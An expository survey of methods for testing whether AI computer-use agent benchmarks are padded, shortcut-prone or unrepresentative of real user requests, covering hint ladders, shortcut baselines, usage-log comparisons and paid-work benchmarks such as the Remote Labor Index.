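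*Synthetic TLX* (2026), a study of people's workload, has the design closest to a test for padding. It uses three versions of each of three tasks, which include drafting an email and navigating a website. One version is a baseline, another makes the task itself more complex, and the third adds an unnecessary burden. The study uses simulated agents to forecast how demanding people would find each version, but doesn't compare the agents' success rates. Benchmark makers could compare agents' scores across the same three kinds of versions to see whether agents lose more points to complexity or to needless work.

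### Adding hints in stages

A tester can also add information to a task. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues describe a hint ladder, in which agents attempt the same task repeatedly and get more help at each stage. The tester writes all the hints in advance, so that nobody can tailor them to the results, and keeps the verifier, model, budget and retry policy the same.

For the expense claim, the first hint might be that some employee details are missing from the form, the second that an earlier report contains them, and the third the name of that file. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest that if a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the agent may have lacked context rather than ability. If agents need a lot of guidance, the difficulty is probably more robust. The team proposed giving agents increasingly specific hints on Terminal-Bench but did not run the test.

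Other researchers have run simpler hint tests, though mostly outside computer use. In *Visual Cipher Bench*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents puzzles made of line drawings without explaining the rules. For ten of the puzzles, they wrote one hint that states the rule and another that only describes how to represent the puzzle's state. The second hint is a control, in case extra text or general guidance helps by itself. Three models attempted each puzzle three times under each condition.

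| Hint | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.2% |
| Representation only | 16.7% |
| Rule only | 51.1% |
| Both | 57.8% |

Giving agents the rule helped far more than giving them the control hint, so most of the gain came from the hint's content. On puzzles where the main challenge was to infer a rule from examples, accuracy rose from 0% to 85.2%. On logic puzzles it rose only from 3.7% to 22.2%, so agents had trouble carrying out the solution even when they knew the rule.

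The large jump doesn't make these puzzles unfair, because the drawings contain the evidence for the rule and the benchmark is meant to test whether agents can find it. A tester therefore has to know what the task should measure before deciding whether a hint has exposed a fault.

When a hint contains several facts, it is harder to tell which one helped. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated project in which an agent has to get lamps made. A hint raised one agent's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial, but it covered where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands worked well. The agent's attempts showed that the advice about stands mattered most. Without it, the agent had turned down folding stands because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part instead of with the budget.

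In a test from *FlashAdventure* (2025), which has agents play adventure games on screen, the agent received a hint whenever it went 100 steps without reaching a new milestone. It reached one milestone of a Sherlock Holmes game in 1,000 turns without hints, and all of them within 758 turns with hints. This suggests that the agent could operate the game and mainly lacked knowledge of what to do next. But the hints came from a complete walkthrough, so the result doesn't show how little help would have been enough.

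Hints can also make agents do worse. *InnovatorBench* (2025) tests agents on AI research problems and, in one experiment, gives them the true solution. Scores rose on designing loss functions and rewards but fell on building or filtering datasets. The agents tried to copy the solution exactly but often couldn't write the code for it. A hint may therefore lower the score even when it contains the information the agent was missing.

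### Naming the method

Bercovich uses a similar change to check the verifier. The tester temporarily adds the method and hints to the instruction, then sees whether an agent can produce an answer that the verifier accepts. If it can, Bercovich concludes that the difficulty was in choosing the method, and that the verifier is fair to agents that choose the named one. If the agent still fails, the verifier is worth examining more closely.

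One of the OSWorld tasks that Epoch AI reviewed shows what this test might catch. The user asks for rental cars at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The verifier also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be set to noon, which the request doesn't mention. A tester could explain exactly how to search the site and sort the cars by size, and the agent might still fail because it left a different time selected. Since the agent did everything the user asked, the tester would know to look at the verifier.

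AutomationBench ran this kind of check by giving small models hints that named the commands to use. The high scores showed that the verifiers accept at least one way of doing most of the tasks, but not that they accept every valid way. A tester can get better evidence by repeating the check with a second method, preferably one that the task's author didn't think of.

A guided agent can also fail because it can't carry out the method. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents had to match the results of published AI research, and some received a short description of the original method's main idea. One agent's plan followed the idea, but its program never generated any of the data the method depends on. The tester therefore needs to read the failed attempt and run the reference solution before blaming the verifier.

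### Stating a disputed fact

Reviewers often think an instruction leaves something out, while its author says anyone in the field would know it. Bercovich proposes adding the disputed fact to the instruction and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to easy, it was mostly testing whether the agent knew that fact. Bercovich considers such a task weak, whichever side was right about what people in the field know.

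If adding the missing fact to the instruction barely changes the pass rate, its absence wasn't what made the task hard. The task author can then leave the fact in, which resolves any objection that it was missing and keeps the task about as hard.

The test is useful because careful reviewers disagree about what a task can leave unstated. Epoch AI's two reviewers found that the more someone knew about the conventions for slides, images or code, the less likely they were to call an instruction fatally ambiguous. An expert may therefore miss an ambiguity that would stop an ordinary user's assistant, while a novice may object to the omission of something a competent assistant should know. Stating the fact shows how much the disagreement affects the score, but not which reviewer is right.

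Bercovich's verdict needs an exception for tasks in which finding the fact is part of the work. Telling the agent where to find the missing employee details might make the expense claim much easier, but the user would normally expect an assistant to look for them. The tester should first check whether the agent could have found the fact in its files, websites or messages. In the car task, the agent could not have learned from the request or the rental site that the user wanted noon.

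### Answering a two-source question from one source

In a shortcut baseline, the tester leaves the request unchanged but withholds something the task supposedly needs. If the agent succeeds anyway, the task didn't need it. In the Tesla task, for example, a tester could block Craigslist and grade only the agent's answer about the lease. That answer would probably be just as good without the trailer listings.

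Language researchers used this method before anyone applied it to web agents. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, contains "multi-hop" questions, which are meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard setting, a model receives those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine facts from them. It scored 67.08 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, while the best system on the leaderboard scored 69.76.

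One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve was set up to protect. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

People could take such shortcuts too. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person, place or thing, graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37. Another group, who didn't see one of the two linked paragraphs, scored 82.06. Min and colleagues then examined 100 of these questions and judged that only 27 required both paragraphs.

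They also tried to fix the problem with better decoys, using irrelevant paragraphs chosen to fool their model. Its score fell to 46.84, but rose to 60.10 after they retrained it with decoys of the same kind. The new decoys had made the questions harder until the model was retrained, but had not forced it to connect two facts. If benchmark makers harden a task with lookalike records, agents' scores could also fall and then partly recover once developers train them on similar tasks.

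Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, used shortcuts to filter questions while building a dataset. They explain the problem with a simple calculation. Suppose a model gets each step of a question right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Doing all $k$ steps properly works with probability $p^k$, which falls as the question gets longer, while the shortcut still works with probability $r$. The question therefore rewards the full chain of reasoning only if

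$$r < p^k.$$

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of four steps, its chance of completing all four, $p^k$, is about 66%. A shortcut that works 70% of the time would succeed more often than doing all four steps.

Their filter tests whether each step depends on the one before it. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The filter hides Nujoma's name in the second question and gives the question to a model along with a set of paragraphs. If the model can still find the answer, the second step doesn't depend on the first, and the filter drops the pair. Only 26.5% of the second-step questions passed.

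A model that reads one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. When Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt MuSiQue without its filter, the same kind of model scored 59.2, so the filter probably accounts for most of the difference between the two benchmarks.

A question can require every step and still be one that nobody would ask. To answer one MuSiQue question, the reader must work out who introduced the Louis XVI style at court, who her mother was, where the mother died, and when Napoleon occupied that city. A shortcut baseline can show that a source is unnecessary, but a source it doesn't rule out may be necessary only because of how the author wrote the question.

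### A search agent on WebVoyager

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, a study of web agents, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran a shortcut baseline. They were suspicious of WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, because the reported success rates of several agents were close to 90%. A language model had written many of WebVoyager's tasks, using modified tasks from an older benchmark as seeds.

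One baseline agent writes a Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It never uses a site's menus, filters or forms. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so about half of the benchmark doesn't require navigation within a site.

Xue and colleagues built a replacement called Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and ran the search agent on 100 of them. It solved 22% overall, with success rates of nearly half on easy tasks, 18% on medium ones and 3% on hard ones. The difficulty labels depend on how many steps a person needed, so most of the longer tasks required more than a quick search. But the search agent can also fail because a task requires ten open tabs, so its failure doesn't show that every step is useful.

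A task can be realistic even if an agent can solve it with a Google search. Someone who wants to know a museum's opening hours would be happy with an answer from Google. Solving the task this way undermines only the claim that it tests navigation. In their main experiment, Xue and colleagues told agents not to use Google Search, which isolates navigation better but adds a restriction that few users would impose.

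### Computer use without the screen

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports a similar test on OSWorld, in which coding agents attempted the tasks mainly through typed commands. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 49.9%, without any special software for controlling the screen. After the researchers audited the results, the figures rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same models score about 78% when they use the screen in the ordinary way.

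These results support Epoch AI's estimate that agents can do nearly half of OSWorld with little or no clicking, and suggest the true share may be higher. *WeaveBench* (2026) tested an agent that never sees the screen. When the same judge graded both, the agent did about as well on OSWorld as one that used the same model with screenshots.

A failed shortcut is harder to interpret, because the task may really need the screen or the agent may just lack the right commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen and command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks with identical goals, starting states and verifiers. The best screen agent passed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. Much of that gap came from missing commands. When the team used feedback from the verifiers to expand the command-line agent's set of commands, its pass rate rose to 69.3%.

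The screen still helps on some tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents using the screen with Claude Code working through commands, on 343 tasks in programs that support both. Using the screen, GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0%. Claude Code passed fewer but was at least twice as fast. The agents differed as well as the interfaces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of seeing the screen.

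Benchmark makers who want to test screen use could run a command-line agent on a task before making it longer. If a short script can fill in ten rows of a spreadsheet, it can probably fill in a hundred, and the extra rows would mostly penalise agents that click. For this reason, *Learn from Move* (2026) questions how much the design of screen-based benchmarks should depend on longer workflows, and instead introduces six small tasks in three matched pairs.

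## How far are benchmark tasks from what people ask for, and does the distance change the results?

A benchmark can be unrealistic even if nobody has padded its tasks. If most of its tasks involve spreadsheets and most users want help with email, a good score is weak evidence that an agent will help them. To measure this mismatch, researchers need a record of what people asked an agent to do and a way to compare it with the benchmark's tasks.

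### Comparing benchmarks with 76,155 real sessions

In *REALCLAWBENCH*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) used logs from OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands for its users. They sorted 76,155 sessions and the tasks of several benchmarks into the same categories, then measured how much the mix of tasks in the sessions differed from the mix in the benchmarks.

Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $p_c$ be the share of real sessions in category $c$, $q_c$ the share of benchmark tasks in it, and $m_c$ the average of the two. The divergence is

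$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. Suppose there are only two categories, code and web tasks. If 75% of users' requests but only 25% of a benchmark's tasks are about code, the divergence is about 0.19. If users ask only about code and the benchmark has only web tasks, the divergence is 1, and replacing a tenth of those web tasks with code tasks would lower it to about 0.76.

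Total variation, a simpler measure, is the share of a benchmark's tasks that would have to change category for the two mixes to match. In the first example, it is 50%. The last column of the table gives a separate score, explained below, for the wording of the instructions.

| Benchmark | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Total variation | Intent signals (out of 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 0.271 | 6.37 |
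| WildClawBench | 0.283 | 0.370 | |
| Claw-Eval | 0.335 | 0.538 | 3.20 |
| WorkArena | 0.607 | 0.798 | |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 | 0.804 | 3.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 | 0.971 | 4.73 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.38 |
| OSWorld | 1.000 | 1.000 | |

The team built the 281 RealClawBench tasks from these sessions, so a close match is expected. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions that were not used to build the tasks, and RealClawBench was still the closest, at 0.120.

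Lv and colleagues also compared the same 281 tasks with the same sessions by broad task type and got a divergence of 0.029 instead of 0.146, presumably because the categories were different. The order of the benchmarks is therefore more informative than the exact values.

### Why a divergence of 1 doesn't make OSWorld unrealistic

The 1.000 for OSWorld and WebArena means that none of their tasks shared a category with any OpenClaw session. But all of those sessions came from employees of one organisation, who mainly used the agent for software development, such as fixing code, searching a codebase or building a prototype. Few of them would have needed it to duplicate slides or find a product in an online shop.

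Lv and colleagues describe the comparison as a measure of alignment with one population of users, and warn that a divergence of 1.000 doesn't make a task unrealistic. Real requests from a school secretary might also have a divergence close to 1 from these sessions. Even Terminal-Bench, whose contributors are asked for work that people are paid to do, has a divergence of 0.905.

The sessions also provide little evidence about work on a screen, because OpenClaw's tools here were for files and commands. Tasks that depended on the state of a graphical interface were among those most likely to be excluded when the team built its benchmark. A fair test of OSWorld would need a similar log from people who use agents on ordinary desktops.

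A benchmark with low divergence can also contain padded tasks. The bagel comparison with three shops and the ranking of ten would both count as shopping research, so replacing one with the other wouldn't change the benchmark's divergence.

### Intent signals that padding can raise

The last column of the table comes from eight yes-or-no rules that a program applies to each instruction. They check whether the instruction:

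- asks for an action, such as creating or fixing something
- names an existing folder, project or other workspace
- involves a concrete file or other product
- sets a constraint, such as a format or a quantity
- lists at least two operations
- requires running a command, test or conversion
- depends on something already in the workspace or conversation
- gives a visible condition for being finished

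A benchmark's score is the average number of rules its instructions satisfy. Lv and colleagues take the lower scores of other benchmarks, compared with RealClawBench's 6.37, as evidence that those benchmarks underrepresent requests tied to a user's own files and circumstances.

But the team had rewritten the users' messages as standalone instructions before scoring them, and some of the signals may come from the rewriting. One published task, to write a script for an educational animation, specifies the exact output path, seven class names and the video's dimensions. The rules measure how explicit an instruction is. That explicitness is useful for grading but may not match how the person originally asked.

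Padding can also raise the score. The question about the price of a dozen bagels would satisfy few of the rules. The inflated version, with its ten shops and written memo, would probably satisfy more, even though it is further from what the customer wanted.

### What people ask computer-use agents to do

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent that works with a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) and recorded their commands over three weeks of ordinary desktop use. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 programs, most often in Microsoft Office.

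Many of the commands were short, such as inserting a table or changing the font and its size. GPT-5, which participants used, completed 52.5% of them. Four other models later attempted the same commands and completed between 37.9% and 48.5%.

Agents can therefore fail at ordinary requests, even when nothing has been added to make them harder. For example, the agents could often set a document's margins to "narrow" but failed when asked for custom margins, which required opening a dialog box and filling in several fields. When GPT-5 completed only part of a command, it got through 68% of the required steps on average. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current agents would probably do better.

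The success rates apply only to tasks that participants chose to hand over. Some participants avoided tasks involving banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped requesting kinds of work that the agent had repeatedly failed. Dropping the failed kinds of work raises the success rate and favours GPT-5 over the other models, because those were tasks that GPT-5 was bad at. Even with this advantage, GPT-5's lead of four percentage points over Claude Sonnet was not statistically significant.

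Participants also wanted help that completion scores don't measure. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." They wanted the agent to explain an unfamiliar menu, or tell them where they were and what they could do next.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a larger and more varied group of users. On its website, a visitor sets up a virtual machine and writes a task, which two anonymous agents attempt on identical machines. The visitor watches both recordings, marks whether each agent succeeded and picks the better one. The team analysed 2,201 votes from 1,058 people.

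The requests average about 17 words, compared with 272 in Odysseys. Many have no single right answer. A language model classified only 20.7% of 1,000 sampled requests as similar to OSWorld's tasks. People most often wanted to find information online or create content, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation.

These tasks come from users, but not necessarily from their everyday work. Most participants were paid to submit a task they cared about and judge the result, and some may have thought of one only because they were asked. The team also removed tasks that required an account or a payment, which excludes much of what people do online.

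A short request can be enough if the agent can find the missing details itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote the 108 tasks in *The Tool Decathlon* on this principle, for agents that operate applications through direct commands. In one, the agent must update a company's records of job candidates from a set of résumés. The instruction doesn't specify a format, but the existing entries show what the user expects. This is fairer than the rental-car task, which required a noon pick-up without stating it.

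Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in that study, completed 38.6% of the tasks. The team took its tasks from websites or wrote them to reflect what users need, so the tasks are better evidence of how to write a fair short request than of what people usually ask for.

### The same tasks in different people's words

Computer Agent Arena differs from other benchmarks in the goals and wording of its tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the wording. It took 74 tasks from two existing benchmarks, 38 of them from Odysseys, and had a language model rewrite each one in the voices of different people. The 44 personas include domain experts, retired people, young adults and busy professionals. The agent saw only the rewritten request, but it could ask the simulated user questions.

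Nine models met an average of 68.9% of requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the rewritten requests. Each model lost between 28% and 45% of its original score.

The ranking changed too. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on the original instructions but seventh when the requests came from older adults, while Grok 4.6 went from sixth to first. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since several models had similar scores.

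Not all of the loss was the agents' fault. The team examined the 1,230 cases in which a rewritten request led to a lower score than the original. In 59.9% of them, the agent acted on what the user had mentioned but got at least one requirement wrong. In another 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned, some of which may have been demands such as keeping a page open.

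In 11.2% of the cases, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to. One simulated user, for instance, wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, so the agent stopped before sending it. The agent failed the task because the checker required a sent offer, but the user rated the agent five out of five.

The personas are a weakness because a language model played all of them. *PersonaCUABench* cites a study in which 451 people took the place of simulated users. The simulated users were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. Real people may therefore leave out even more than these personas did.

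### Different users need different benchmarks

Evidence on how real requests develop over a longer conversation comes mainly from coding. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with an agent in JetBrains' programming tools. It focused on sessions with at least three user messages, which made up a third of the total.

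Bug fixes and new features made up about 45% of the messages in these sessions, but 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark. In the other messages, engineers asked the agent for help with work such as explaining code, planning a change or reviewing work already done. They often switched between these activities.

The researchers applied the same classification to three public collections of coding sessions, and all three differed from the JetBrains data and from one another. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that benchmark makers should name their intended users and measure what those users do. The same is probably true of computer-use benchmarks, since an accountant and a student planning a holiday need different things from a browser.

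The mix of tasks can decide which agent comes first. If $w_c$ is the share of a group's requests in category $c$ and $s_c$ is an agent's success rate there, its expected success rate for that group is

$$\sum_c w_c s_c.$$

RealClawBench's results show how a benchmark's mix of tasks could affect which model scores higher. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed nearly the same share of all tasks, 65.8% and 65.0%. GPT-5.5 led 70.2% to 66.1% on tasks that create files, while Opus led 68.6% to 64.4% on questions about data and code. A team that mostly wants new files might therefore do better with GPT-5.5, even though Opus scored slightly higher overall.

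Differences of four points on fewer than 100 tasks could be due to chance, but some gaps are much larger. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, passed 56.1% of the questions but only 25.1% of the file-creation tasks, so its overall score could more than double depending on the mix of the two.

Making a benchmark more realistic doesn't always change its results. Real users often reveal their requirements gradually, so Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into successive messages. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but had no consistent effect on how many tasks they solved. The researchers then added questions about the code, which raised the tasks' measured similarity to the JetBrains sessions from 59.6 to 77.8 out of 100, but they again saw no stable change in the order of the results.

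The personas had a much larger effect, probably because they could omit requirements or add new ones. Slinko and colleagues kept every original requirement and changed only the point at which the agent learned of it. These two experiments suggest that realistic wording matters most when it changes what the agent knows or what the user wants.

### Do user-written tasks change the ranking?

Wang, Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" between Computer Agent Arena and fixed benchmarks. Their comparison includes the five agents below. The first column follows the site's main leaderboard, and the other columns give each agent's rank among those of the five with a result.

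| Agent | User-written tasks | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

OSWorld ranks agents in nearly the same order as user-written tasks do. Nine of the ten pairs of agents are in the same order, and the two agents in the remaining pair have adjacent ranks. The two web benchmarks match the user-written tasks less closely, with three of six pairs in the same order on WebVoyager and four of six on Online-Mind2Web.

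A chart in the same study puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS on user-written tasks, which would add one more disagreement with OSWorld. The two agents are close enough for this to matter little. The leaderboard converts votes into ratings, and ignoring ties, an agent that is $d$ points ahead of another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

UI-TARS is 28 points ahead of Operator, so it should beat Operator only about 54% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 is 144 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and should win about 70% of the time. OSWorld gets that larger difference right.

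A sixth agent, CoAct-1, is a better example of a reversal. It combines clicking with writing code, and it scored well above Claude Sonnet 4 on the revised OSWorld, with a success rate of about 60%. But on user-written tasks, people judged 41.8% of its attempts correct and 52.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The team found that CoAct-1 often used code on tasks that were easier to do by clicking.

Other differences between the two tests may have contributed. CoAct-1 had 150 steps on OSWorld but 50 here, and its rating is based on 110 votes. Participants also watched screen recordings, which showed little of what its code was doing.

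The team also divided 1,000 user-written tasks by similarity to OSWorld and ranked the agents separately on each group. This comparison removes most of the other differences, because the judging method and step limit were the same for both groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both, but UI-TARS did relatively better on tasks that resembled OSWorld's. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of tasks can affect a ranking, although only 207 of the tasks were similar to OSWorld's.

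### Work that clients had paid for

If padding were the main reason agents fail long tasks, agents should do much better on long tasks that somebody needed. *Remote Labor Index* gives some evidence about this. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers who had already completed them. The projects include architectural drawings, video editing and game development, and each comes with the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work.

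The freelancers reported that the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. That is about seven times as long as the median task in *OSWorld 2.0*. Agents may use any software and method, so the index measures the ability to do remote work in general, not just to operate a screen.

The team tried grading with detailed rubrics but found them inadequate, especially for design work, because a result could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Human evaluators instead compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

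In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The best agents were already completing more than 60% of OSWorld's tasks, so success on short tasks was not good evidence of readiness for professional work. Artificial difficulty is unlikely to explain the low score on the index, because most of the projects were work that someone had been willing to pay for.

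By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement. The score had risen sixteenfold in 13 months, so the 2025 result, like the early scores on OSWorld, was not a lasting limit. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes reported above-human scores for several recent models on the revised OSWorld, but Fable 5.2 still fails more than half of the projects.

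The index shows that long, unpadded work can be very hard for agents, but not that any particular synthetic task is hard for the same reasons. An agent might fail a freelance project because it produced an amateurish-looking animation, and fail a ten-shop ranking because it closed a tab.

### Do benchmark scores predict results in use?

The most direct test would compare agents' benchmark scores with how well they do for people who use them every day. No published study appears to have done this for computer-use agents. The closest evidence is again from coding.

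*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares people's ratings of software agents with benchmark results. For each category of task, it measures how much the ratings and the benchmark score changed when one model replaced another. Benchmark gains were a fair guide to people's preferences when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the correlation between the two changes was 0.66), but not between Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 (−0.11).

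The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and two pairs of models are too few to show which result is typical. People's ratings may also reflect things the benchmarks don't measure, such as how clearly an agent explains what it has done. Ratings and benchmark scores agreed most closely on testing and administrative tasks. Administrative tasks are closer than bug fixing to what most computer-use agents do.

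Companies that deploy agents should have better data, but many have no benchmark scores to compare it with. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams evaluated their agents without a fixed set of test tasks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the product.

### What realism costs

Lv and colleagues removed names, passwords and company details from real user sessions, rebuilt the files each task needed, and had people review the result, so that the tasks would be safe to publish and possible to grade. Only 281 tasks remained from 76,155 sessions. The mix of broad task types hardly changed, but the team acknowledges that tasks involving private services or unstable websites were more likely to be dropped. The original logs remain private, so outsiders can't check how closely the tasks match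 what people asked for.

The people who share their data may also differ from other users. Lv and colleagues studied one organisation's employees, and Odysseys used browsing histories from paid volunteers. The freelancers who supplied projects for the Remote Labor Index received an average of $41 per project, and they may have preferred to share work they were proud of or that a client didn't mind making public.

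Live accounts and websites are hard to reset between attempts. To simulate a realistic Gmail inbox, *The Tool Decathlon* would have needed hundreds of accounts to send the messages and a way to restore the inbox before every run. It uses a locally hosted email server instead. This keeps the cluttered inbox and makes the test repeatable, but the agent no longer works in the program most people use. Tasks on live sites can also become outdated, which Dong and colleagues list among the causes of misleading scores.

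Many real goals are also hard to grade. Lv and colleagues dropped tasks that needed subjective or aesthetic judgement, so RealClawBench can check that the animation script exists and contains the right scenes, but not whether the animation would help a student. Mazeika and colleagues kept such work and accepted the cost of human graders, but they excluded projects that required talking to a client, which is a large part of many freelancers' work.

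### Can unrealistic tasks still rank agents correctly?

Because of these drawbacks, a benchmark maker could reasonably prefer synthetic tasks, since every agent faces the same tasks from the same starting point and anyone can repeat the test. On Computer Agent Arena, each pair of agents gets whatever task a visitor writes. Wang, Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 200 votes on a pair to reliably detect a modest difference, with one agent winning 57% of comparisons. Synthetic tasks may also rank agents correctly even when scores on them don't match scores on real tasks, as in WebChoreArena's comparison with live sites.

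Anthropic reports scores for four models on both the Remote Labor Index and OSWorld 2.1, a later version of *OSWorld 2.0*. These scores allow a rough check of whether a fixed benchmark ranks agents in the same order as paid work.

| Model in Anthropic's table | OSWorld 2.1 (partial score) | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 41.3% |
| Second model | 87.2% | 21.3% |
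| Third model | 83.5% | 17.9% |
| Fourth model | 79.5% | 20.8% |

Five of the six pairs of models come in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them differ greatly in size. Fable 5.2 is only two points ahead of the next model on OSWorld 2.1, while on the Remote Labor Index it succeeds on almost twice as many projects. Someone who saw only the OSWorld 2.1 scores might decide that the best model wasn't worth a higher price.

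We should expect some agreement, because a much stronger model tends to be better at most things. Almost any demanding test, even one full of pointless rankings, would put the models of 2026 above those of 2024, so this kind of agreement is weak evidence that a benchmark's tasks resemble real work. Close rivals and agents with different designs, such as CoAct-1, are harder to rank, and they are also where a buyer most needs a ranking.

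Benchmark makers can get some of the advantages of both approaches by freezing a set of tasks based on real requests and publishing new sets as those requests change. Lv and colleagues tried this by making 34 new tasks from their later sessions. GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.8%, although Opus had been slightly ahead on the original 281. The gap on the new set is only three or four tasks, so a company choosing between the two models would need a larger set, preferably drawn from its own employees' requests.
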